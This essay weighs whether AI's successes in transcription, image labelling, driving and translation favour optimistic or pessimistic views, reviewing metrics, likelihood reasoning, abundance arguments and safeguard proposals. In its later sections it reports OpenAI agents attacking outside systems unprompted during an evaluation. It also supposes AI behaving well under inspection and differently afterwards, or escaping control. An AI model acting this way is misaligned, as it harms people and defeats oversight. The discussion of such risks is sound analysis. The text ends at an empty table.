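# Do AI's concrete achievements support an optimistic or a pessimistic view of its future?

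## The four achievements and what they could be evidence for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do work for which people need perception, language or judgement. Four of its goals are to transcribe speech, recognise what a picture shows, drive a car and translate between languages. Researchers pursued these for decades with modest results. Progress has been fast since about 2012, and the public now uses services that do all four. Google Translate alone handles hundreds of billions of words a day, according to *Machine Translation*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026).

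People draw opposite lessons from this history. Some see the start of an age of abundance, in which AI makes goods, services and knowledge so cheap that scarcity largely ends. Others see AI's power growing faster than anyone's ability to direct it. Both appeal to the same track record, which should include the technology's failures, delays and side effects as well as its successes. Knowing what the four kinds of system do and what their scores measure helps in judging which view the record supports.

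### The four tasks and their scores

Speech recognition turns a recording into the words that someone spoke. Its standard score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system wrongly substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a caller says "please call the dentist before noon on Friday" and the system writes "please call up a dentist before on Friday". It has added "up", put "a" for "the" and dropped "noon", so it has made three errors over eight words, a rate of 37.5%. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through a real telephone call with a higher rate, in which "phone upstairs" came out as "form of stores" and there were ten errors against thirteen spoken words, or 76.9%. The rate can pass 100% because a system can add any number of words.

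The word error rate counts every error equally, so writing "a" for "the" counts as much as losing "noon", though only the second may make a caller miss an appointment. According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers generally agree that it would be better to give more weight to words like "Tuesday", but they have struggled to agree on a score that works for every use. The rate also depends heavily on the recordings. People speak more slowly and clearly to machines than to each other, and a quiet room, a close microphone and a familiar accent all help. This is why leading systems around 2023–24 got fewer than 3% of words wrong in English audiobooks but about a quarter wrong at dinner parties.

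Image classification assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bicycle" or "beagle". The usual score is accuracy, the share of pictures that the system labels the same way people did. A looser version, top-five accuracy, counts a success if the right label is among the system's five best guesses. Accuracy misleads when one label is rare. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a program that labels every scan "healthy" is 99% accurate but misses every tumour. Medical testers therefore report both the share of tumours that the system catches and the share of healthy scans that it wrongly flags.

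An autonomous driving system must do much more than produce a label. Many times a second, it must work out where the car is, detect other road users, predict what they will do, choose a path, and steer and brake. There is no answer key, because several manoeuvres may be acceptable. Developers and regulators instead count events on the road, chiefly crashes per million miles and the number of times a person had to take over. They compare the crash rate with that of human drivers. A fair comparison requires similar roads, weather and traffic for both. It also requires a great deal of driving, because deaths are so rare per mile that a small fleet could go years without one and still be more dangerous than the average motorist.

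Machine translation converts text from one language into another. Human raters judge the result for adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally), usually on a scale. Human rating is the most accurate method, but it is slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic scores day to day. One of them, chrF, compares short runs of letters in the machine's version with those in a human translation. Precision (P) is the share of the machine's letter runs that occur in the human version, and recall (R) is the share of the human version's runs that occur in the machine's. The score is 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the human version is "witness for the past". The machine output "witness of the past" has a P of 0.906 and an R of 0.855, so it scores 0.86, while "past witness" scores 0.62. However, moving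 a long phrase to the wrong place may hardly change the score, and chrF does not measure whether a whole document is coherent. Newer scores such as COMET come from models trained to predict human ratings.

A benchmark is a fixed, scored test that lets researchers compare systems with each other and with people. A system has reached human parity on a benchmark when it scores at least as well as the people in the comparison. This result applies only to that test and that group of people. In the early 1950s, a machine at Bell Labs recognised the ten spoken digits with 97 to 99% accuracy, but only when they were said by a single speaker whose patterns it had stored. General speech recognition was still decades away.

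### The method they share

Older speech recognisers had separate components for matching sounds, storing pronunciations and estimating which words were likely to follow which. Specialists trained each component separately, and a mistake in one passed on to the next. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single neural network replaced these components.

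A neural network is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. At first the numbers are random, and so is the output. Training consists of feeding in an example, such as a recording of speech, comparing the output with the correct transcript, and shifting every number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This is repeated over an enormous collection of examples. Nobody writes down rules for what a vowel sounds like, so whatever the network does with vowels comes from these adjustments.

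Speech recognition and translation owe much of their success to the quantity of training data. OpenAI trained its speech system Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, often with imperfect transcripts. Tabrej and colleagues attribute Whisper's ability to handle noise and unfamiliar accents to the size and variety of this data. Another system, wav2vec 2.0, first trained on 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts, by picking out the correct version of hidden stretches of sound from a set of wrong ones. It then needed as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach the best results of its time on a standard benchmark. Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and the proceedings of the United Nations alone supply about ten million sentences in six languages.

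The designs overlap as well. Speech recognition and translation can both use a network in which one half condenses the input and the other half produces the output a piece at a time. Networks that detect visual features by sliding a small filter across a picture also work on sound, where the filter slides along in time. Self-driving cars fit this pattern less well. They use networks for vision and much of the prediction, but developers have often added detailed maps, hand-written rules and extra sensors.

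Because the four successes came from one method, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four separate ones. Once the method had worked on speech and pictures, nobody should have been astonished when it worked on translation.

### The camps

In September 2026 the news agency AFP sorted the public debate into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle, in a guide that eNCA published as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The doomers it lists include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The accelerationists oppose regulation and believe that technological progress is inevitable and fundamentally good. The investor Marc Andreessen is their best-known voice, and the guide also places Jensen Huang,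 head of the chip maker Nvidia, in this group. The middle consists of large companies such as Google and Microsoft, so that category describes how firms behave in politics more than what anyone believes about the future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different alternative to both extremes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without being anything like a separate species.

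Such maps simplify, and some writers object to them altogether. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies where others see two opposing sides. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list many issues on which people differ, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and how much anyone can influence a technology's direction. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. The two camps they argue against are people who worry about harms such as bias and inequality and people who worry about human extinction. These differ from AFP's two camps, since both consist of worried people.

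The labels are still useful if they have a fixed meaning. Here, an optimist expects AI's effects on people to be good on balance, and a pessimist expects them to be bad on balance or thinks the risk of catastrophe is unacceptably high. Neither label depends on how capable someone expects AI to become. In its chart of public figures, the website Doom or Bloom similarly separates how much they expect civilisation to change from whether they lean towards doom or bloom.

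### Ability, benefit and control

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether AI will become more capable, whether people will benefit, and whether AI will stay under control.

People can have high hopes for what AI will be able to do and still worry deeply about controlling it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies doing most to make AI more capable, both signed a public statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, asks how developers who built something smarter than people would keep it on people's side. This is the problem of alignment, of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. On ability, Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence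 combine a claim about where AI is heading with one about speed and scale, so someone can accept the direction but doubt the timetable.

People can be pessimistic about AI's benefits without expecting it to become especially powerful. Bristow and colleagues describe critics who reject much of the recent excitement about AI and see a negligible chance of a machine escaping human control in the foreseeable future. These critics worry about biased decisions, mistreated workers and environmental damage. They think the problem is who builds and uses the systems, and even a mediocre system can do plenty of harm if a court or an employer relies on it.

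People who are calm about controlling AI may still worry about its other risks. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an October 2026 interview by Lehmann (2026), Kaplan rejects the predictions of doom, even after a run of incidents with rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row), but he sees real risks elsewhere.

The four achievements do not bear equally on these questions. A falling word error rate is direct evidence about ability. It is weak evidence about benefit unless we know who uses the transcripts and for what, and even weaker evidence about control, because a speech recogniser has no means of resisting its operators.

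### When a record supports a view

A track record can fit a view perfectly and still lend it no support, because it may fit the rival view just as well. Philosophers of science have a rule for this, the law of likelihood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* states it, evidence supports one hypothesis over another exactly when the evidence is more probable if that hypothesis is true than if the other is. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio:

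likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if view A is right) / P(evidence, if view B is right)

A ratio of one means that the evidence favours neither view, and the further the ratio is from one, the more the evidence counts.

An invented example shows the effect. In 2010, three people estimate the chance that machines will transcribe, classify, drive and translate well enough for ordinary use by the mid-2020s. The optimist and the pessimist both say 90%, the pessimist because fear of powerful AI makes sense only if AI becomes powerful. Someone who doubts that the methods will ever work outside the laboratory says 30%. When the successes arrive, the ratio between the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates is 0.9/0.9, or one, so the successes favour neither of them over the other. The ratio between either estimate and the doubter's is 0.9/0.3, so the successes count three to one in favour of those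 who expected AI to become capable.

Multiplying the ratio by the odds a person held beforehand gives their new odds. Suppose an onlooker in 2010 thought the doubter of AI's ability was twice as likely to be right as the believer. The odds for the believer were then 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 2, or 60%, so the onlooker now thinks the believer is more likely to be right. If the same person held odds of 4 to 1 that AI would be good for people, and considered only the optimist's and the pessimist's views, the odds after the successes would still be 4 to 1.

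Speech, images, driving and translation share a method, so their evidence can't be combined by multiplying. If each counts three to one against the doubter, the combined figure is well below the 81 to 1 that multiplication gives. Multiplying would be valid only if, on each view, success at one task left the chance of success at the others unchanged. The choice of examples also inflates the total, since these four are on the list because they worked. A fair test would include projects that began with equal promise and achieved little.

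Even if success alone has a ratio of one, meaning that optimists and pessimists thought it equally likely, the details of the record can still favour one side. Suppose both sides gave success a 90% chance, but the optimist thought that, if the systems succeeded, there was an 80% chance that people would find and fix the worst harms as use spread, while the pessimist put that chance at 40%. The probability of success with the harms fixed was then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% for the optimist and 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% for the pessimist, so that outcome would favour optimism by two to one. If the harms went unfixed, the probabilities would be 18% and 54%, and the record would favour pessimism by three to one.

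Even this depends on the kind of pessimist. Someone who fears only systems far more capable than people might also have given an 80% chance that a translation program could be repaired, and the ratio would return to one. So we need to look, in each camp's arguments and then in the history of the four technologies, for an outcome that only one side had good reason to expect.

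## The optimistic case: from past successes to abundance

Most people who expect abundance from AI treat speech recognition, image classification, self-driving cars and machine translation as early points on a rising curve, and argue from the curve to a much richer world. Their writings differ in tone and timetable, but the same four premises run through most of them:

1. AI's ability will keep rising.
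2. The price of any given level of ability will keep falling.
3. People will use this cheap ability to produce what is now scarce, including health care, energy, teaching and scientific research.
4. The gains will reach most people.

Since plenty of pessimists accept the first two premises, evidence that favours optimism in particular has to bear on the third and fourth.

### The main statements

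*Abundance* (2012), by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler, came out before most of the recent successes, and AI is only one of the technologies it covers. The book opens with aluminium, which was once more precious than gold because nobody could extract it cheaply from its ore. Electrolysis then made it so cheap that people throw it away. Diamandis and Kotler think much of today's scarcity is similar, because the world has plenty of water and sunlight but lacks cheap ways to use them.

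The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his argument in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) on charts of how much computing a dollar buys. He still predicts, as he did long before, human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, counts all three authors among the writers most hopeful about the future, but notes that people in this circle are often deeply gloomy about the present.

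Marc Andreessen is more combative. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he wrote his 7,000-word essay "Why AI Will Save the World" because he thought hysteria about AI had reached Washington. According to Fortune (2023), the manifesto he published four months later ends with a list of enemies and envisions intelligence and energy "too cheap to meter" and goods as cheap as pencils. Andreessen trusts open markets to bring about this abundance.

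Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He writes that with those two things and good governance, we could in theory have anything else.

The most detailed account comes from Dario Amodei, whom AFP's guide lists among the doomers. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what might happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and running in millions of copies. Unlike Andreessen, he spends much of the essay on what could hold back the benefits.

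### Ability and price

In support of the first premise, Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. He reports similar gains in many other fields, including translation. He also relies on scaling laws, which describe a regular relationship between a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it.

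The four achievements are good evidence that AI's ability has risen a long way, but weaker evidence that it will keep rising, because performance on each task has a limit. A speech recogniser, for example, can't become more accurate once it gets every word right. The premise concerns systems that keep moving on to new tasks, so the success of one method at several different tasks supports it more than any individual score does.

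Further progress also takes rapidly increasing resources. Altman writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step up takes ten times the resources, three steps take a thousand times. Altman still sees no reason for investors to stop, because he thinks the economic value of each step grows even faster. Speech recognition fits this claim poorly. A transcript with a third of its words wrong is nearly useless, while one with 3% wrong is good enough for many purposes, so the value jumps somewhere in between. Reducing the errors further to 1% adds much less.

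Altman estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. As evidence, he says the price per token (a word or piece of a word) of OpenAI's models fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. If costs kept falling tenfold each year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost one cent in five years. If they instead halved every 18 months, the pace he gives for Moore's law, it would still cost about $100.

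Translation supports this premise best of the four. A free website can now do work that once required a paid professional, at least where a rough version will do. Speech recognition has followed a similar path, and OpenAI released Whisper for free. Driving supports the premise much less. Cheaper computing makes the automated driver cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the car, its sensors and its electricity.

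### What cheap intelligence could buy

The third premise has the same difficulty. Suppose a taxi ride costs $20, of which $12 pays the driver. A free artificial driver would cut the price to $8, but making it a better driver would not lower the price further. Every good can become as cheap as a pencil only if the other costs fall too.

Altman answers that machines will bring down those costs as well. He suggests that if people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, the robots could then dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. The cost of intelligence would eventually approach the cost of electricity. Of the four achievements, only driving involves moving a heavy machine among people, so only driving bears directly on this part of the argument. It also fits the common method least well. The record therefore gives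 its weakest support to the part of the argument on which the promise of cheap physical goods most depends.

Amodei approaches the problem by asking what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence may be just as useless when something else is in short supply. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
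- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down even inventions that work, and he gives nuclear power as an example.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

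He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, though not around physical laws. For instance, a better experimental method might replace some research on live animals.

Biology is his main example. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used for general gene editing. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his resulting prediction of 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in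 five to ten years.

The argument is serious, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. An idea can look overdue once we know that it works, and some of those 25 years may have gone into building the tools that made it usable. Faster discovery also doesn't guarantee that patients will be treated sooner. According to Amodei's June 2026 essay, drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, which would be most of the period his prediction covers. He proposes reforms for this reason.

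Image classification supports the more modest part of this premise, since a program that reads scans helps where doctors are scarce. Speech recognition and translation could bring lessons to students who have no teacher in their language. But none of the four is much evidence that AI can do research. They learned from recordings, pictures and texts for which people had mostly supplied the right answers, whereas a researcher has to find answers that nobody has yet. Amodei makes a related distinction between AI as a tool for analysing data and the "virtual biologist" he has in mind, which designs and runs experiments. His evidence includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. It is far more relevant to discovery than a low word error rate.

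Even intelligence may stay scarce for some time. In his September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman imagines that ten gigawatts of computing might be enough either to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on earth. If computing is limited, he writes, we will have to choose between them. He wants to build enough to avoid the choice, but until someone does, AI will have to be rationed even if it is cheap.

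### Who would receive the gains

Andreessen supports the fourth premise by arguing that a company with a valuable technology earns most by selling it to the whole world, so competition spreads the benefit without anyone having to plan it. A farmer with a cheap phone, for example, can use much the same free translation service as a banker. Amodei likewise notes that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without needing charity.

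But people can have access to a product without sharing in the income from it. A translator can use free translation software and still lose their livelihood. The spread of free software is evidence about access, but only weak evidence about wages or who owns the companies.

Amodei is less confident about this premise than about the others. He argues that technology responds well to intelligence, but that economic development also faces corruption, weak institutions and distrust. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Even with a constant population, 20% growth from his starting figure of about $2,000 a head gives roughly $5,000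 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level only at the end of the period. By June 2026 he was warning of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which growth comes easily but is hard to share.

Other optimists think the evidence already contradicts the worry about jobs. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) predicts the "most magical" period any generation has lived through, provided people do not spoil it. Messer, who co-founded an AI company, recalls forecasts that automation would eliminate truckers, radiologists and translators, whose occupations correspond to three of the four achievements. Yet US unemployment stayed between 4.3 and 4.5% through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026, and he describes radiologists as overwhelmed with work.

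This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now. It doesn't show what happened to particular trades, because the national rate would barely move if every translator in the country lost their job. Messer also cites inflation of 3.8% in April 2026 as a sign that demand for workers was strong. But the abundance argument predicts that things will get cheaper, so that figure is some evidence against it. It doesn't refute the argument, since oil prices, tariffs and interest rates also affect inflation, but cheap AI had not yet made everyday goods cheap.

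### Changes of position in 2026

Amodei still believes in AI's benefits but has become more worried about the speed of its progress. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, applies the definition of powerful AI from his hopeful essay to the dangers. In it, he wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he was calling for slower progress, an idea that he says made little sense in 2023. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. In the same essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, whereas in 2024 he had counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part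 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still rejected a complete halt.

According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman responded favourably to the September proposal. Andreessen has shown no similar shift. On 5 January 2026 his investment firm, a16z, reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation in which he calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced.

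Karpf also notes that Amodei's company was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a possible $30 trillion market. Altman and Andreessen have money or careers at stake in AI too. These interests are a reason to check their figures. They give less reason to doubt Amodei's warnings than his promises, since a slowdown could reduce his company's sales.

### What an optimist has to show

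Danaher offers a way to test such arguments. On his definition, a techno-optimist believes that good outweighs bad in the world, or will do so, and that technology is an important part of the reason. To defend it, someone needs four premises of a different kind from those above:

- a **facts** premise, about how things are or will be;
- a **values** premise, about what counts as good and bad;
- an **evaluation** premise, that the facts come out good by those values;
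- a **technology** premise, that technology plays a key part in this outcome.

The strongest form of the optimistic view is that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The weakest form is that the good may prevail by a small margin, and that technology is important but not decisive. Among the writers on abundance, Andreessen is near the strong end, while Amodei, who says that success is not guaranteed, is closer to the middle.

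One of the five critiques of optimism that Danaher considers is that people disagree about values. More income and choice, for example, may not improve life for someone who prefers to live simply. An optimist can respond by showing gains on many measures at once, such as health, education and wealth, so that nearly everyone finds something they care about. Amodei's essay takes this approach, with chapters on health, mental health, poverty, peace and work.

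Another critique is that people get used to each improvement and want the next. Altman comes close to conceding this when he writes that wonders become routine and that expectations will rise as quickly as capabilities. Danaher replies that adaptation mainly affects how satisfied people feel, and doesn't undo gains such as longer lives.

The sustainability critique, that growth may exhaust finite resources, is harder to dismiss. Optimists answer that technology uses less and less material for each unit of output. An aluminium drinks can, for example, weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics reply that total material use can still rise if people make enough cans. The same problem applies to AI's energy use. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a second, but he also wants a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure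 every week. One gigawatt could power nearly three billion such queries an hour, so we can infer little about total consumption from the small amount of energy each query uses. Another version of the critique is that the universe itself will run down, and Danaher can reply only that physicists might be missing something.

Another objection is that machines alone are not enough, because people can use them for good or ill. Danaher agrees that a society also needs institutions that generate ideas, select the beneficial ones and turn them into working technology. Markets select what is profitable and democracies select what is popular, and neither reliably selects what is good. Altman's argument therefore depends heavily on "good governance", a condition he mentions only in passing.

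Danaher thinks the most important critique is that optimism about the distant future is irrational, because nobody can predict technology well enough to justify it. Progress has been uneven, with long quiet periods and lucky breakthroughs, so a smooth curve drawn from past data may mislead, even for a price that falls tenfold every year. He notes that the same critique applies to confident pessimism. But pessimists' inability to predict the future doesn't justify optimism, and he concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible.

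He defends a modest optimism based on human agency. He argues that it is reasonable to believe technology could help the good to prevail. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together, and people are more likely to try if they believe they can succeed, so he thinks they should cultivate that belief and act on it. In support, he cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence their outcome.

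Generalizing from patients to humanity is a large step, because hope may lead a patient to take better care of herself but may just as easily lead the public to leave the work to someone else. Danaher guards against this by requiring action as well as belief, which rules out the view that progress will arrive whatever anyone does. The four achievements fit his modest version of optimism reasonably well, since engineers and institutions spent decades making them work, but we can't conclude from them that people will choose equally well next time.

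### Better, or good?

Another philosopher, Peter Königs, objects to Danaher's definition. He thinks optimists need to believe only that technology makes things better, not that the good will prevail. Danaher had rejected this standard as too easy to satisfy, because if the world stayed miserable but everyone got an extra ice cream each week, things would be better and there would still be little cause for optimism. Königs replies that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is surely an optimist, whatever she thinks about the overall balance of good and evil. We usually want to know whether to welcome a technology, which requires comparing the world with it to the world without it.

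Königs adds that defining optimism simply as expecting things to get "better" ignores risk. On his refined definition, an optimist about a technology thinks it is worth having, given its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone who gives AI an 80% chance of improving life and a 20% chance of wiping out humanity is therefore a pessimist, even though she thinks a good result is more likely. This is because, weighted by probability, the loss outweighs the gain if it is more than four times as large.

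The four achievements could support the claim that technology makes things better, one technology at a time, if the benefits of each outweigh its harms. They could hardly show that the good will prevail, because that also depends on war, disease, politics and much else that speech recognition doesn't affect. On Königs's refined definition, they are even less useful for judging future AI. A record of mistranslations and misread pictures can show how often such systems fail in ordinary ways, but none of these systems could have wiped out humanity, so their failures are little guide to whether the chance of future AI doing so is 20% or one in a million.

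## How optimists make room for safeguards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that the risk of an AI disaster depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk "very small". He rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice", in which the risk is a fixed property of the technology, though people often speak of it that way.

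Most optimists agree that somebody has to take precautions, but they disagree about whether that should be customers, courts, engineers or governments, and about how much to slow AI development for them. A safeguard can be any rule, test, design feature or institution meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as a lawsuit, a software patch or a pause in training.

### Leaving it to markets and the courts

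Andreessen, who trusts open markets to spread AI's benefits, argued in his 2023 essay that existing law can handle most misuse of AI because most of the bad things people might do with it are already crimes. He added that defenders can use AI too.

David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026, takes a similar view of the companies' own warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down together, but competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to this. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a waiver from that law or for an approval process that would override product liability.

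Product liability makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause. This gives them a reason to prevent accidents, and no official has to guess in advance what might go wrong. Sacks also warns that the US could lose its lead over China, which he puts at six to nine months, if it imposes too many rules, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says that fear of AI is "becoming a panic".

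Liability works badly when the possible harm is larger than the company's worth, and it can't be enforced at all if the harm is human extinction. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $100 billion on removing the risk, even though this would prevent five times as much expected damage.

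The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) adds that liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. The European Union, for instance, had to change its rules so that standalone software will be treated as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Governments can also restrict companies without passing new laws. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

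### Learning by building

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, compares AI to the jet engine, which nobody could have made safe before it existed. Engineers built jet engines, learned how they failed and refined them until people could cross an ocean in a twin-engine plane without worrying.

Jerry Kaplan, who rejects the predictions of doom, reaches a similar conclusion in his interview with Lehmann. He thinks AI's near-term risks, like those of any powerful technology, deserve public attention. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he doesn't extend the comparison to agents.

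This approach assumes failures will come early, do little enough damage for people to recover, and show engineers what to fix. The four achievements support it better than any other position on safeguards. Developers of speech recognisers counted the errors in transcripts, changed the data or the network, and counted again. They didn't need a theory of safe speech recognition first, and no transcription error could stop them from trying again.

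The analogy between AI and engines has limits. An engine that explodes on a test stand doesn't prevent anyone from building a better one, but an AI system that escaped human control might. An AI system could also behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards, which an engine can't do.

Amodei accepts part of the engineers' argument. In his September essay, he writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak to misbehave in informative ways. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. The attack by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An engineer could fairly call the attack a warning that did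 little harm, but companies may not learn enough from it before a far more harmful failure.

### Releasing in stages

OpenAI calls its version of learning from experience iterative deployment. In 2019 the company released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version in February to the full model in November, while it watched for misuse. The idea is that real users expose problems laboratory tests would miss, and that the public and lawmakers can adjust to several small changes more easily than to one large one.

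Correcting problems after release works only if harm shows up before it spreads too far and the company can reverse course. A company can block users or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights, the numbers set during training.

More seriously, some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during an evaluation, and companies use new models internally to help build the next ones. Amodei therefore wants governments to be able to block the internal training and use of dangerous models as well as their sale. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one of its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

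### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up some technologies more than others, favouring those that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that programmers can prove secure. In 2023 he named this approach d/acc, in which the "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other things, and "acc" for "acceleration". An air filter is defensive in this sense because it removes a virus whether it came from a sneeze or a terrorist's laboratory, and it works without anyone having to identify the attacker.

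Buterin also distrusts any plan that relies on one group staying ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he criticises what the writer Scott Alexander calls "plan C", in which careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and so must accelerate. His own proposals include open access to models, defences spread among many people, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

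These proposals conflict somewhat, because open access helps attackers as well as defenders. Defence also tends to be slower, since defenders have to install filters and patches almost everywhere, while an attacker needs only one building with poorly filtered air or one unpatched computer. Nobody has a comparable defence against an AI system much cleverer than the people it is acting against. If defences take years to spread, Buterin's approach may also require slowing down the most advanced AI.

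### Slowing down at a danger threshold

Under Amodei's approach, a company decides in advance what level of ability would be dangerous, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability and, if the model has it, strengthens its safeguards before going further. Anthropic has had a published policy based on such thresholds since 2023.

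In his November essay, Amodei proposes to write this approach into law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block models that crossed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI models to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

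He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that it also helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow.

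Amodei thinks six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much difference such measures would make to the arrival of dangerous abilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median figures:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
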